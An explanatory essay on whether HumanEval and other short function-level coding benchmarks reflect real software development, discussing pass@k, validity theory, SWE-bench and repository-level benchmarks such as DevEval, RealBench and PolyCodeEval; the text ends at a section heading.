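# Whether HumanEval and Other Short Coding Benchmarks Represent Real Software Development

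## What HumanEval and similar benchmarks test

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems for measuring how well a language model writes code. OpenAI released it in July 2021 together with Codex, a model trained on public code. A version of Codex powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Each problem requires the model to write a single Python function. A grading program runs the function on a handful of inputs, and the score is the share of problems on which every output is right. Scores are easy to compute and compare, and researchers have relied on them heavily. For example, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) summarizes several years of progress as a rise from single-digit success rates to over 95% on benchmarks like HumanEval.

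Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, often in response to a vague request. People have disputed whether HumanEval scores provide any information about that work almost since the benchmark appeared. The dispute extends to every function-level benchmark, a test set in which each task is to write one function or short program from a description, with no surrounding project.

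### One problem, from prompt to grade

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large fraction of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub already held solutions to many existing exercises. For example, more than ten public collections there contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. A problem copied from such a source might have tested only whether Codex could recall a published solution.

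Each HumanEval problem gives the model the signature of a Python function, which names the function and its inputs, followed by a docstring, a plain-language description that often includes an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function. It does not see the reference solution, which is a human-written answer, or the unit tests, which each run the code on a chosen input and check the result. Each problem has an average of 7.7 tests.

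In HumanEval's `words_string` problem, the docstring describes a string of words "separated by commas or spaces", and the function must return the words as a list. Given "Hi, my name is John", it should return the five words without the comma. The copy on Hugging Face includes the reference solution, which replaces every comma with a space and then splits the text at the spaces. It also includes six tests and two placeholder checks that cannot fail. Two of the six tests repeat the docstring's own examples, and another shortens one of them. The other three cover a doubled comma, an empty string, and a comma with spaces on both sides between two names.

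Chen and colleagues printed eight of Codex's attempts at this problem. Four split the text only at spaces, which leaves the comma attached to "Hi,", and they fail the first test. Two split only at commas and return "my name is John" as one word. A better attempt splits at spaces and trims stray commas from each piece. It passes four tests, then fails on the empty string because it returns a list containing one empty word instead of an empty list. HumanEval gives no partial credit, so this attempt scores the same as the others.

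The eighth attempt passes. It reads the text character by character, drops commas and starts a new word at each space. This is wrong because "One,two", with no space after the comma, would become the single word "Onetwo". The paper lists the attempt as correct because none of the tests puts a comma directly between two words.

The grading program that OpenAI published marks each attempt as passed, failed or timed out. It comes with a warning to run model-written code only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a harmful program away from the rest of the computer.

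### Why the grader runs the code

Before 2021, most researchers graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They often used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share. This works badly for code because programs that look different can behave the same, and a small change in text can make a correct program fail. For example, `return s.replace(",", " ").split()` solves `words_string` and behaves exactly like the much longer reference solution, but looks little like it. Removing the `replace` call leaves `return s.split()`, which was one of Codex's failures.

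Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's right and wrong answers and plotted them for four randomly chosen problems. The scores overlapped so much that BLEU could not separate the two groups, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that BLEU sometimes moved in the opposite direction to correctness.

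Chen and colleagues also justified using tests by noting that software teams usually require new code to pass unit tests before accepting it. This is a fair reason to prefer tests to text overlap, but it doesn't mean that passing tests is all a team requires.

### The pass@k score

Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different programs on different tries. HumanEval results therefore come as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions to a task passes all its tests. To estimate it, the evaluator draws n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, counts the number c that pass, and computes

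pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Averaging the result over all problems gives the benchmark score.

Suppose a model produces 10 samples for a problem and 3 of them pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of those groups contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. A more obvious method uses the observed success rate of 0.3 to compute the chance that at least one of five independent tries passes, which is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832.

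If the model's true success rate were 0.3, the correct answer would be 0.832, and the naive formula would give it if the evaluator knew that rate. But the evaluator has to estimate the rate from the samples, and in repeated runs of ten samples the number of passes would vary around three. Averaged over those runs, the naive formula gives about 0.760, which is too low, while the formula with the combinations gives 0.832. The fraction in that second formula is the share of all five-sample groups in which every sample failed, and any particular group has a 0.7⁵ chance of failing completely, so the fraction is correct on average. Chen and colleagues proved the general case and showed that the naive formula consistently underestimates. They drew 200 samples for each of 164 problems, which meant running 32,800 programs.

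### The scores of 2021 and what the authors claimed for them

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), solved 28.8% of the problems on one try. GPT-3, a general-purpose model OpenAI had released the year before, solved none, and the openly available GPT-J solved 11.4%. With 100 tries per problem, Codex solved 70.2% according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its results table.

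The problems vary widely in difficulty, which the averages don't show. Codex had a 90% chance of passing on a single try when asked to add one to every number in a list, but a 17% chance when asked to sum the odd numbers in even positions. It succeeded only about once in 200 tries when given a function that scrambles text by rotating letters in groups of three and asked to write the function that undoes it.

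Extra training on material closer to the test raised the score considerably. Code on GitHub includes configuration files, scripts and class definitions, so Chen and colleagues regarded it as a different distribution from the one HumanEval samples, and they suspected that the mismatch reduced Codex's performance. They trained the model further on standalone functions from contest sites and open-source projects. Such functions need only built-in features or standard libraries. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems on one try and 77.5% with 100 samples. Some of that gain probably reflects practice at this form of task, but the extra examples were also filtered for correctness, which may have helped too.

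"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the paper that introduced HumanEval, makes modest claims for the benchmark. It says the problems assess "language comprehension, algorithms, and simple mathematics", and that some are comparable to simple software interview questions. It also says a strong student fresh from an introductory course should solve a larger fraction than Codex did. In a separate experiment that chained together simple text operations, such as converting to lowercase or dropping every third character, each added step cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. The paper notes that a person who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number. It describes coding as "a broad activity" that involves much more than turning docstrings into functions, and mentions finding bugs and writing tests. Its discussion of the labour market adds conferring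 with colleagues, writing design specifications and upgrading existing systems.

Chen and colleagues did relate their method to real programming, which they observed often involves repeated attempts and bug fixes. They proposed that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes the tests approximates this process. The approximation is loose, because a programmer whose code fails reads the error and changes the program accordingly, whereas each of the 100 samples is generated independently of the others. The selection also relies on the same tests that determine the grade. Chen and colleagues were aware of this second problem and tried selecting without the tests, by taking the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word fragment). Codex-S then solved 44.5% of the problems, about seven percentage points more than with a single sample,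 compared with a gain of about 40 points when the tests were used to select from the 100 samples.

### MBPP and APPS

Two other function-level benchmarks date from the same year. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 tasks that crowd workers with basic Python knowledge wrote for entry-level programmers. The descriptions are typically one sentence long, and the reference solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 50. Each task has three tests, which the model sees in its prompt, unlike HumanEval's. In a random sample of 100 tasks, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved processing lists, with some overlap. The largest model in the study solved 59.6% of tasks with 80 samples per task.

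Some of the crowd-written tasks were ambiguous or had tests that did not match the description. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of them by hand. On 100 tasks that exist in both versions, the edits raised the same model's score from 63% to 79%.

APPS is bigger and harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from coding-practice and contest sites and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. Problem statements average 293 words and human solutions average 18.0 lines. Problems in the test half of the set have an average of 21.2 tests each. Many problems call for a complete program that reads input and prints output. The best model in the original study, GPT-Neo, fully solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none at competition level. APPS problems are still self-contained, with everything the solver needs in the statement.

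### Tasks from real projects

The main alternative is the repository-level benchmark, in which each task is to add or change code in an existing multi-file project (a repository). The best-known example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which criticized HumanEval and similar benchmarks for consisting mostly of problems solvable in a few lines. Its tasks come from ordinary work on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project reviews and may merge.

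Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and has to produce an edit. The reference solution is the merged change, which edits an average of 32.8 lines across 1.7 files.

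Grading still means running unit tests, which are hidden from the model. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check whether the model's edit resolves the issue. Tests that passed both before and after the fix check that the edit has not broken something else. In one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test for whether the issue is resolved runs the function on the same expression and checks the answer. HumanEval could include such a test, but the SymPy task differs in that the model must find the fault in a large body of unfamiliar code.

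In the original SWE-bench study in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the issues. It could not explore the project and had to write its edit in one pass, using files chosen by a keyword search. When given exactly the files that the real fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%. Most later systems use agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools to read files, run code and make edits. The software around a model can greatly affect its score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval set-up to 28.3% with a more elaborate one. A repository-level score therefore reflects both the model and its tools, which is less true of a HumanEval score.

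OpenAI also found that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them, with three people judging each task, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI thought it was probably too strict. In August 2024, with help from the original SWE-bench team, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the full benchmark. Part of the rise may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. The developers estimated that fewer than one in ten Verified tasks would take an experienced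 engineer more than an hour. Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, although the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

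## What it means for a benchmark to represent real work

People who say that a benchmark represents real software development may be making any of three claims. The content claim is that its tasks resemble the tasks programmers do. The ranking claim is that models with better scores also do better on real development work. The level claim is that the score matches the share of real tasks a model would complete, so a model scoring 90% would complete about 90% of them.

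A typing test for secretaries shows how one claim can hold without the others. Applicants type ten letters from handwritten drafts, and the score is the share of letters with no mistakes. If the job consists of typing letters like these, all three claims may well be true. In a law office where secretaries type a few short letters a day and have time to correct them, the test still resembles part of the job, but an applicant who scores 90% may be no better a secretary than one who scores 70%. In a travel agency where secretaries book trips by phone, the test doesn't resemble the job, but its scores could still rank applicants correctly if careful typists are also careful with dates and ticket numbers. An applicant who scores 90% might then get 50% of bookings right, and one who scores 60% might get 30% right, so the scores would put them in the correct order but greatly overstate how well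 both do the job.

The level claim can also hold on average while the ranking claim fails. If a group of applicants averages 80% on the test and later completes 80% of its work, the averages match even if the applicants who typed best did worst as secretaries. But if each applicant's score is close to the share of work they later complete, the ranking must also be right, except among applicants whose scores are nearly tied.

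US regulators drew a similar distinction for hiring tests. In *Questions & Answers* on their 1978 guidelines for employee selection, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies accept a typing test as a basis for ranking applicants to a typing pool, where typing is most of the job and finished pages measure productivity directly. But if a warehouse job requires lifting 50 pounds and lifting more brings no benefit, an employer may reject applicants who can't lift 50 pounds but should not rank the rest by how much they can lift. The agencies add that evidence for a particular passing score doesn't justify ranking the people who passed. HumanEval could be useful as this kind of pass-fail test. A model that cannot write a ten-line function is unlikely to be much help in a large project, but a model scoring 95% won't necessarily help more than one scoring 90%.

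A benchmark score shows how often a model would succeed at real work only under strict conditions. If someone drew 164 tasks at random from a company's programming work and judged each solution as the company would, a score of 90% would usually be within about five percentage points of the model's success rate on all of that work. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 problems by hand, so that margin doesn't apply to HumanEval, however realistic any single problem looks. The SWE-bench tasks came from real work, but Jimenez and colleagues kept only merged changes with suitable tests, so those tasks aren't a random sample either.

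### Predictive and construct validity

Psychologists developed a vocabulary for these questions because they had to justify tests of traits such as intelligence and anxiety. The standard early account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast an outcome outside the test. To study it, a researcher gives people the test, measures the outcome later and computes the correlation. The test need not resemble the outcome. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because the scores predict something the employer does care about. Content validity requires the test items to be a sample of the tasks that interest the tester.

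Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. It matters when no single outcome fully captures that ability. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. But someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims. The first two results support the anxiety interpretation, and the third counts against ambition.

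"Coding ability" is a construct in this sense. If HumanEval scores correlated with the time programmers save by using a model, that would show predictive validity for time saved. It wouldn't show that HumanEval measures coding ability, because both results might reflect something else, such as how well a model follows written instructions. This matters in practice because companies keep releasing new models and people keep finding new uses for them. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that counsellors often have to predict behaviour when nobody knows how well a test correlates with it, so they must rely on a general idea of what the test measures. Someone choosing a model for an unusual codebase has to do the same.

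They also warned that the outcome used to validate a test may be as flawed a measure as the test itself. Hours saved and code changes accepted each capture only part of a programmer's usefulness, so a benchmark's weak correlation with one of them could result from the outcome being a poor measure.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, HumanEval can be valid evidence that a model writes short functions but poor evidence that it can maintain a large program. Messick described two general threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the ability, or something irrelevant to the ability may affect the scores. Irrelevant influences can lower a score, as when a test of subject knowledge requires difficult reading, or raise it, as when a musician is asked to sight-read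 a piece they have already practised. In coding benchmarks, MBPP's faulty descriptions and tests lowered scores, while having seen the answers during training can raise a model's score. Messick considered irrelevant influences especially important in realistic simulations of work, where the setting can supply clues, so they can also affect benchmarks built from real projects.

### Validity in AI benchmarks

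AI researchers took up these ideas after benchmark scores had become the usual evidence of progress. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress towards a general ability to see or understand language. Raji and colleagues argued that no finite dataset could support such a claim, and that designers had assembled the tests largely from whatever was easily available, without a theory of the ability being tested. They accepted that the benchmarks were useful but objected to calling them general.

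In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) attributed part of the problem to machine-learning researchers' tendency to go straight from a vague concept to a test, with little effort to define the concept. Before writing any tasks, a benchmark designer has to decide whether "coding ability" includes understanding other people's code, or asking what a vague request means.

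*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such gaps are. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, narrowed the list with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmark papers. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets. The paper illustrates the danger of relying on such datasets with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may not do as well with larger numbers. Function-level benchmarks are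 similarly biased towards problems that a few automatic tests can grade.

The review is limited as evidence about coding. Only 5.7% of its benchmarks concerned code generation, and it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably excludes HumanEval. Reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bean and colleagues counted writing a database query from a plain-language question as a complete real-world task, so a short coding task can represent real work when the work itself is short.

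### The argument from score to work

How much evidence is needed to support a claim based on a benchmark depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Math Olympiad problems. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Similarly, a HumanEval score is fairly direct evidence of how well a model writes other short Python functions, but it needs much more support as evidence of how well the model develops software.

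The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a method for setting out that support. The person making the claim lists every step from the observed performance to the conclusion, then looks for evidence on each step. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, names four steps: scoring the performance, generalizing to the test setting as a whole, extrapolating to the real world, and drawing implications for a decision. For coding benchmarks, the argument that a high score shows an ability to do real work rests on five premises:

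1. The tasks are long enough and depend on enough surrounding code.
2. The tasks cover the kinds of work that developers do.
3. A solution that passes the tests is good code.
4. The score reflects ability and not recall of published answers.
5. That ability carries over to work.

In Kane's terms, the premise about passing tests concerns scoring. The premise about recall concerns generalization, because a model that had memorized the answers would do worse on new problems of the same kind. The premises about length, kinds of work and carry-over concern extrapolation. *Validation of educational assessments* lists a realistic context as one form of evidence for extrapolation.

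The content claim depends on the premises about length and kinds of work. It also depends on the premise about passing tests if "resembles the work" includes how people judge the result. Recall doesn't affect it, because a benchmark could reproduce a programmer's week exactly and still give a meaningless score to a model that had memorized the answers.

The ranking claim needs only a comparative version of the carry-over premise, that models with better scores do better work. The other premises can fail without changing the ranking if they fail in the same way for every model. For example, if the tests accept one in ten of each model's wrong solutions, every score except a perfect one rises but the ranking stays the same. Recall of solutions from training data is more likely to change the ranking, because models are trained on different data.

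The level claim holds only if all five premises are true, or if the errors from false premises happen to cancel. Suppose a model passes 90% of a benchmark's tasks, but a tenth of its passing solutions are wrong. Its true success rate on those tasks is 81%. If tasks like these make up half of a programmer's work, and the model completes 40% of the other half, its overall success rate is 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 40%, or about 61%. Errors can also make a model look worse than it is, as when tests reject correct solutions.

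### The case for narrow tests

A test can have practical advantages even if it looks nothing like software development. HumanEval takes few resources to run, whereas each SWE-bench task requires a working copy of a large project. HumanEval is also easy to repeat. Raji and colleagues describe how researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared datasets and automatic scoring in the 1980s, which let them evaluate experiments every hour instead of twice a year. Major breakthroughs remained rare, but researchers could see small improvements and build on them.

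Narrow tests also isolate one skill. When a model fails a HumanEval problem, it probably misread a short description or wrote a faulty function. A failure on SWE-bench might mean that the model never found the right file or that its tools were poor. The simpler test may therefore be more useful for checking whether a change in training improved a model's ability to write code.

The strongest argument for narrow tests is that they can predict things they don't resemble. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of warmth, but its readings agreed with people's sense of hot and cold. They were also more consistent, and the thermometer eventually became the better standard. In AI, Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods that improve results across several benchmarks also tend to improve them on new, real-world tasks.

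*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on two tests of the same capability. The study did not cover coding, but if the pattern extends to it, a short coding test may rank models well simply because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The finding also makes it harder to say what a test measures. For instance, accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other tests of bias.

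Of the three claims, this defence supports only the one about ranking. It also depends on someone checking that scores correlate with useful work, and repeating the check as models change. Bean and colleagues warn that when many researchers try to raise their scores on a popular benchmark, they gradually select techniques that suit that test. A correlation measured among 2021 models could therefore weaken or disappear among later ones.

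## Short programs and missing surrounding code

Using a benchmark score to predict performance on real software work assumes, first, that the benchmark's tasks are long enough and depend on enough surrounding code. The length of a programming task can mean the number of lines to write, the amount of existing code to read first, or the time a skilled person needs. These measures can differ greatly for the same task. A programmer may spend a day tracing a crash through a large program and then fix it by changing one line, or write 200 lines of routine code in an hour.

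HumanEval tasks are short in all three ways, but the number of lines may matter least. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HumanEval solutions average 11.5 lines, and real code often comes in pieces of similar size. *OPENCLASSGEN* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026) collected 324,843 classes from 2,970 open-source Python projects. A class groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. The median class in the collection has 15 lines of code and one method. The merged changes behind SWE-bench are also short on average.

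HumanEval differs from real software development far more in how much code there is to read than in how much there is to write. A HumanEval prompt contains everything the model needs to solve the problem. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 popular Python projects and found that they average 238 files and about 46,000 lines. A programmer working on such a project rarely has to read all of it, but does have to find the relevant parts.

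### Standalone and dependent functions

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that computes the price of an order. As a HumanEval-style exercise, it might look like this:

```python
def order_total(prices, discount):
    """Return the total price after a percentage discount."""
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount / 100)
```

This is a standalone function. In an online shop's codebase, the same job might require a dependent function, which uses code defined elsewhere in the project:

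```python
def order_total(order):
    """Return the total price after the customer's discount."""
    total = Money(0, order.currency)
    for item in order.items:
        total = total.add(item.price.times(item.quantity))
    return order.customer.apply_discount(total)
```

The docstrings are almost identical and the arithmetic is equally easy. But the second version works only if the project has a `Money` class with `add` and `times` methods, and if customers have an `apply_discount` method. Someone could write the function in a minute after reading those classes, but without reading them might reasonably guess that `Money` objects can be added with a plus sign, which could crash the program.

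Models can call functions that don't exist even when they have the relevant code. In one DevEval task, GPT-3.5 had to write a function that connects to a cloud service. The prompt included the project's own `connect` function, but the model called a nonexistent `create_connection` function instead.

The right code for a function can also depend on the parts of the project that will use it. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fetches a user's settings. If the rest of the program only needs the stored settings, the function can just read a file. If a web page uses the result to choose a language and a banner, a function with the same name and input also has to fill in missing values and return the settings in a consistent format.

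Most functions in real projects depend on other code in the project. Li and colleagues analysed more than a million functions from the 50 most popular projects in each of ten topics on Python's main package index. Only 27% were standalone, and the other 73% used something defined elsewhere in the project. About 30% of these dependencies were in a different file. Every function in HumanEval and MBPP is standalone. In CoderEval, an earlier benchmark of 230 functions from 43 real projects, 36% of the functions are standalone.

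The share of standalone functions is smaller in larger projects. Among the 61 projects in RealBench, about 71% of functions and methods are standalone in projects under 500 lines, but only 26% in projects above 2,000 lines. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined functions recently added to well-known projects through pull requests, and classed 22.5% of the Python functions and 13% of the Java functions as standalone. All of these counts come from open-source projects, and the figures for private company code could differ. Still, standalone functions like those in HumanEval seem to be a minority in any project of moderate size.

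### How much the missing code matters

Leaving dependent functions out of a benchmark can distort its scores if models solve them less often than standalone functions. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the functions in DevEval with and without the surrounding code. GPT-4 solved 11.04% of the dependent functions when given only the signature and description, and 53.58% when also given the rest of the file. The same model scored at least 80% on HumanEval.

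The 11% figure is a poor measure of GPT-4's programming ability, because no human could reliably write a function that uses classes they have never seen. Li and colleagues also found that some of the model's successes came from guessing names such as `send_request`. The result with the file is more informative. GPT-4 solved 17.40% of all functions without the file and 53.04% with it. Since 27% of the functions are standalone, these totals imply that its success rate on standalone functions rose from about 35% to about 52%. So once GPT-4 could see the file, dependent functions were no harder for it than standalone ones. Both were still much harder than HumanEval problems, which suggests that dependence explains only part of the difference. Li and colleagues think the surrounding code also helps with standalone functions because it shows the model the program's subject.

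Newer models still benefit from seeing more of the project. *POLYCODEEVAL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 2,324 functions from 58 projects in five programming languages. The model solved 48.8% when given only the function's description and signature. It solved 71.7% with RepoCoder, which searches the project for relevant code, drafts the function, and then uses the draft to search again. Two other, more elaborate search methods did worse, and one of them barely improved on no search. More code therefore helps only if it is the right code and the model uses it correctly.

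Results with surrounding code can also be too optimistic. Benchmark designers often take the latest version of a project, remove one function and ask the model to rewrite it. The project may then contain code that nobody had written when a programmer first needed that function. In one HumanEvo example, the task was to write a function from January 2019, and the search method supplied a similar function from September 2022. When Zheng and colleagues restored each project to its state just before the function was added, pass rates fell by between 10% and 61%. GPT-4's score on the Python functions fell from 34.5% to 26.5%. DevEval used finished versions of its projects, so its 53% probably overestimates how well GPT-4 would have done during development.

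HumanEvo also provides little evidence that functions get steadily harder as their dependencies spread. In Python, GPT-4 solved 32.9% of functions that depended only on their own class and 23.3% of those that depended on code outside it. In Java, it solved 4.9% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. The Java figures come from fewer than 200 functions, and 4.9% is only about three successes.

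### Classes and whole projects

Some benchmarks require more code than a single function. ClassEval contains 100 hand-written Python classes, each with several methods that have to work together. According to Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4 got 37% of these classes right when it wrote each one in a single attempt. They also cite a later study in which models reached 84–89% on artificial classes like these but only 25–34% on classes from real projects. Both tasks involve writing classes, so the gap suggests that asking for longer code doesn't by itself make a test realistic. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some of ClassEval's descriptions were incomplete and that some of its test results could change with the time or the files on the computer.

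RealBench goes further and requires the model to write an entire project. Li, Deng and colleagues collected 61 Python projects created after November 2024. For each one, they give the model a written description and design diagrams that list the project's packages, classes and methods and show how these are connected. They argue that many companies give programmers a design like this instead of a bare request. The score is the share of tests that the model's version passes, with about 50 tests per project.

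The study covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The best average test pass rate in the study was 19.39%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both score above 90% on HumanEval, so a reader who took those scores as the share of real work the models could complete would have greatly overestimated them on this kind of work.

The six models Li and colleagues tested averaged between 22% and 25% on projects under 500 lines and between 6% and 13% on projects above 2,000 lines, depending on whether they wrote everything at once or one file at a time. Li and colleagues summarize the effect of size as a fall from over 40% to under 15%, but only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 40% on the smallest projects. Size isn't the only thing that makes a project difficult, since the models did much worse on projects of 500 to 1,000 lines than on projects of 1,000 to 2,000 lines.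 The amount of detail in the design matters too. When the models wrote one file at a time, removing the diagrams of classes and methods lowered their average from about 16% to about 4%.

Newer models have overtaken all six, and RealBench gave them only one attempt with no chance to run their code. PolyCodeEval, a more recent comparison, tests agents on tasks of different sizes built from the same 58 projects, which reduces the risk that the larger tasks are harder only because they come from harder projects. The table shows the best result for each size. A task counts as solved only if the code passes every test.

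| Task | Average length of code to write | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 28.8 lines | 71.7% |
| One file | 898 lines | 76.7% |
| Whole project | 2,464 lines | 31.0% |

The files are about 30 times as long as the functions, yet the best result for files is slightly higher, partly because it came from an agent that could explore the project. But even without an agent or any search, GPT-5.4 scored 55.3% on files and 48.8% on functions. For files, the model received an outline of the whole file and a description of every function in it, so the longer task came with more information. The two sets also contain different mixes of languages, so the small difference may not mean much. Still, the number of lines to write seems to be a poor guide to difficulty.

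Whole projects are harder, but requiring a model to pass every test exaggerates the drop, because a larger project gives it more chances to fail at least one. For 62.1% of the projects, the best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a version that could be built and run, and those versions passed an average of 92.2% of their tests. If the other projects count as zero, the average is about 57%. That figure can't be compared directly with RealBench's 19.39%, because RealBench used different projects and tests, but it suggests that the older result greatly understates what newer systems can do.

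In PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4 clearly beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on single functions without surrounding code, by 48.8% to 40.4%. But when both models wrote whole projects using the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led by 17.2% to 12.1%. That lead amounts to only three of the 58 projects, so it could easily be chance, but it is a reason to check whether the ranking on short functions carries over to larger tasks.

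### Errors over many steps

A longer task usually contains more steps that can go wrong. When Chen and colleagues chained text operations from a set of 13, each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, Codex would complete a chain of five operations 1/16 to 1/81 as often as a single one. The programs were still short and needed no surrounding code, so the difficulty came from the number of instructions. Codex also had trouble keeping track of variables. When a docstring told it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it left w unchanged and multiplied only two of the numbers.

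If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. Under these assumptions, a model that scores 95% on a test of single steps would complete a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, while one that scores 99% would complete it 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. The first model would have an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps, and the second a task of about 69 steps. A small difference in scores on a function-level benchmark can therefore correspond to a large difference in performance on long tasks.

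In practice, errors are not independent. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tested five models on 300 classes with about nine methods each. The best model got 84.2% of the methods right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got every method right in about 0.842⁹ = 21% of classes, but it did so in 45.6%. Its errors probably cluster, with several wrong methods in the hard classes and none in many of the easy ones. Multiplying an average success rate by itself can therefore make a model look much worse at long tasks than it is.

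A more important objection is that programmers and agents can notice mistakes and correct them. Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong but finds and repairs four out of five of those errors. Only 1% of steps then remain wrong, and the model's chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Success on a long task depends on how many errors go uncorrected, and a single-attempt test like HumanEval doesn't measure how well a model finds its own errors.

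Liang and colleagues measured the benefit of repair on a corrected version of ClassEval. They had each model write a class one method at a time, starting with the methods that other methods rely on. After writing each method, the model ran tests and could make up to three repairs. Across eight models, this raised the share of fully correct classes by 12 to 26 percentage points over the best approach that wrote the code without tests, and the highest share was 71%. The models needed fewer than one repair per method on average. However, the supplied tests covered almost every line of the correct solution. Programmers rarely have such thorough tests before they write the code, and less thorough tests would miss more mistakes. Some of the gain may also have come from the order in which the models wrote the methods.

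Yang and colleagues found that working in steps doesn't always help. GPT-5.4 solved 55.3% of the file tasks when it wrote each file in one attempt and 76.7% when it worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software, which shares its name with the 2021 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 57.3% in one attempt and 56.7% as an agent in Claude Code. In 20 of the 150 tasks, Claude Code crashed or ran past a ten-minute limit, and in some others it stopped before it had written every method. A longer time limit might have improved Claude Code's result.

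### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

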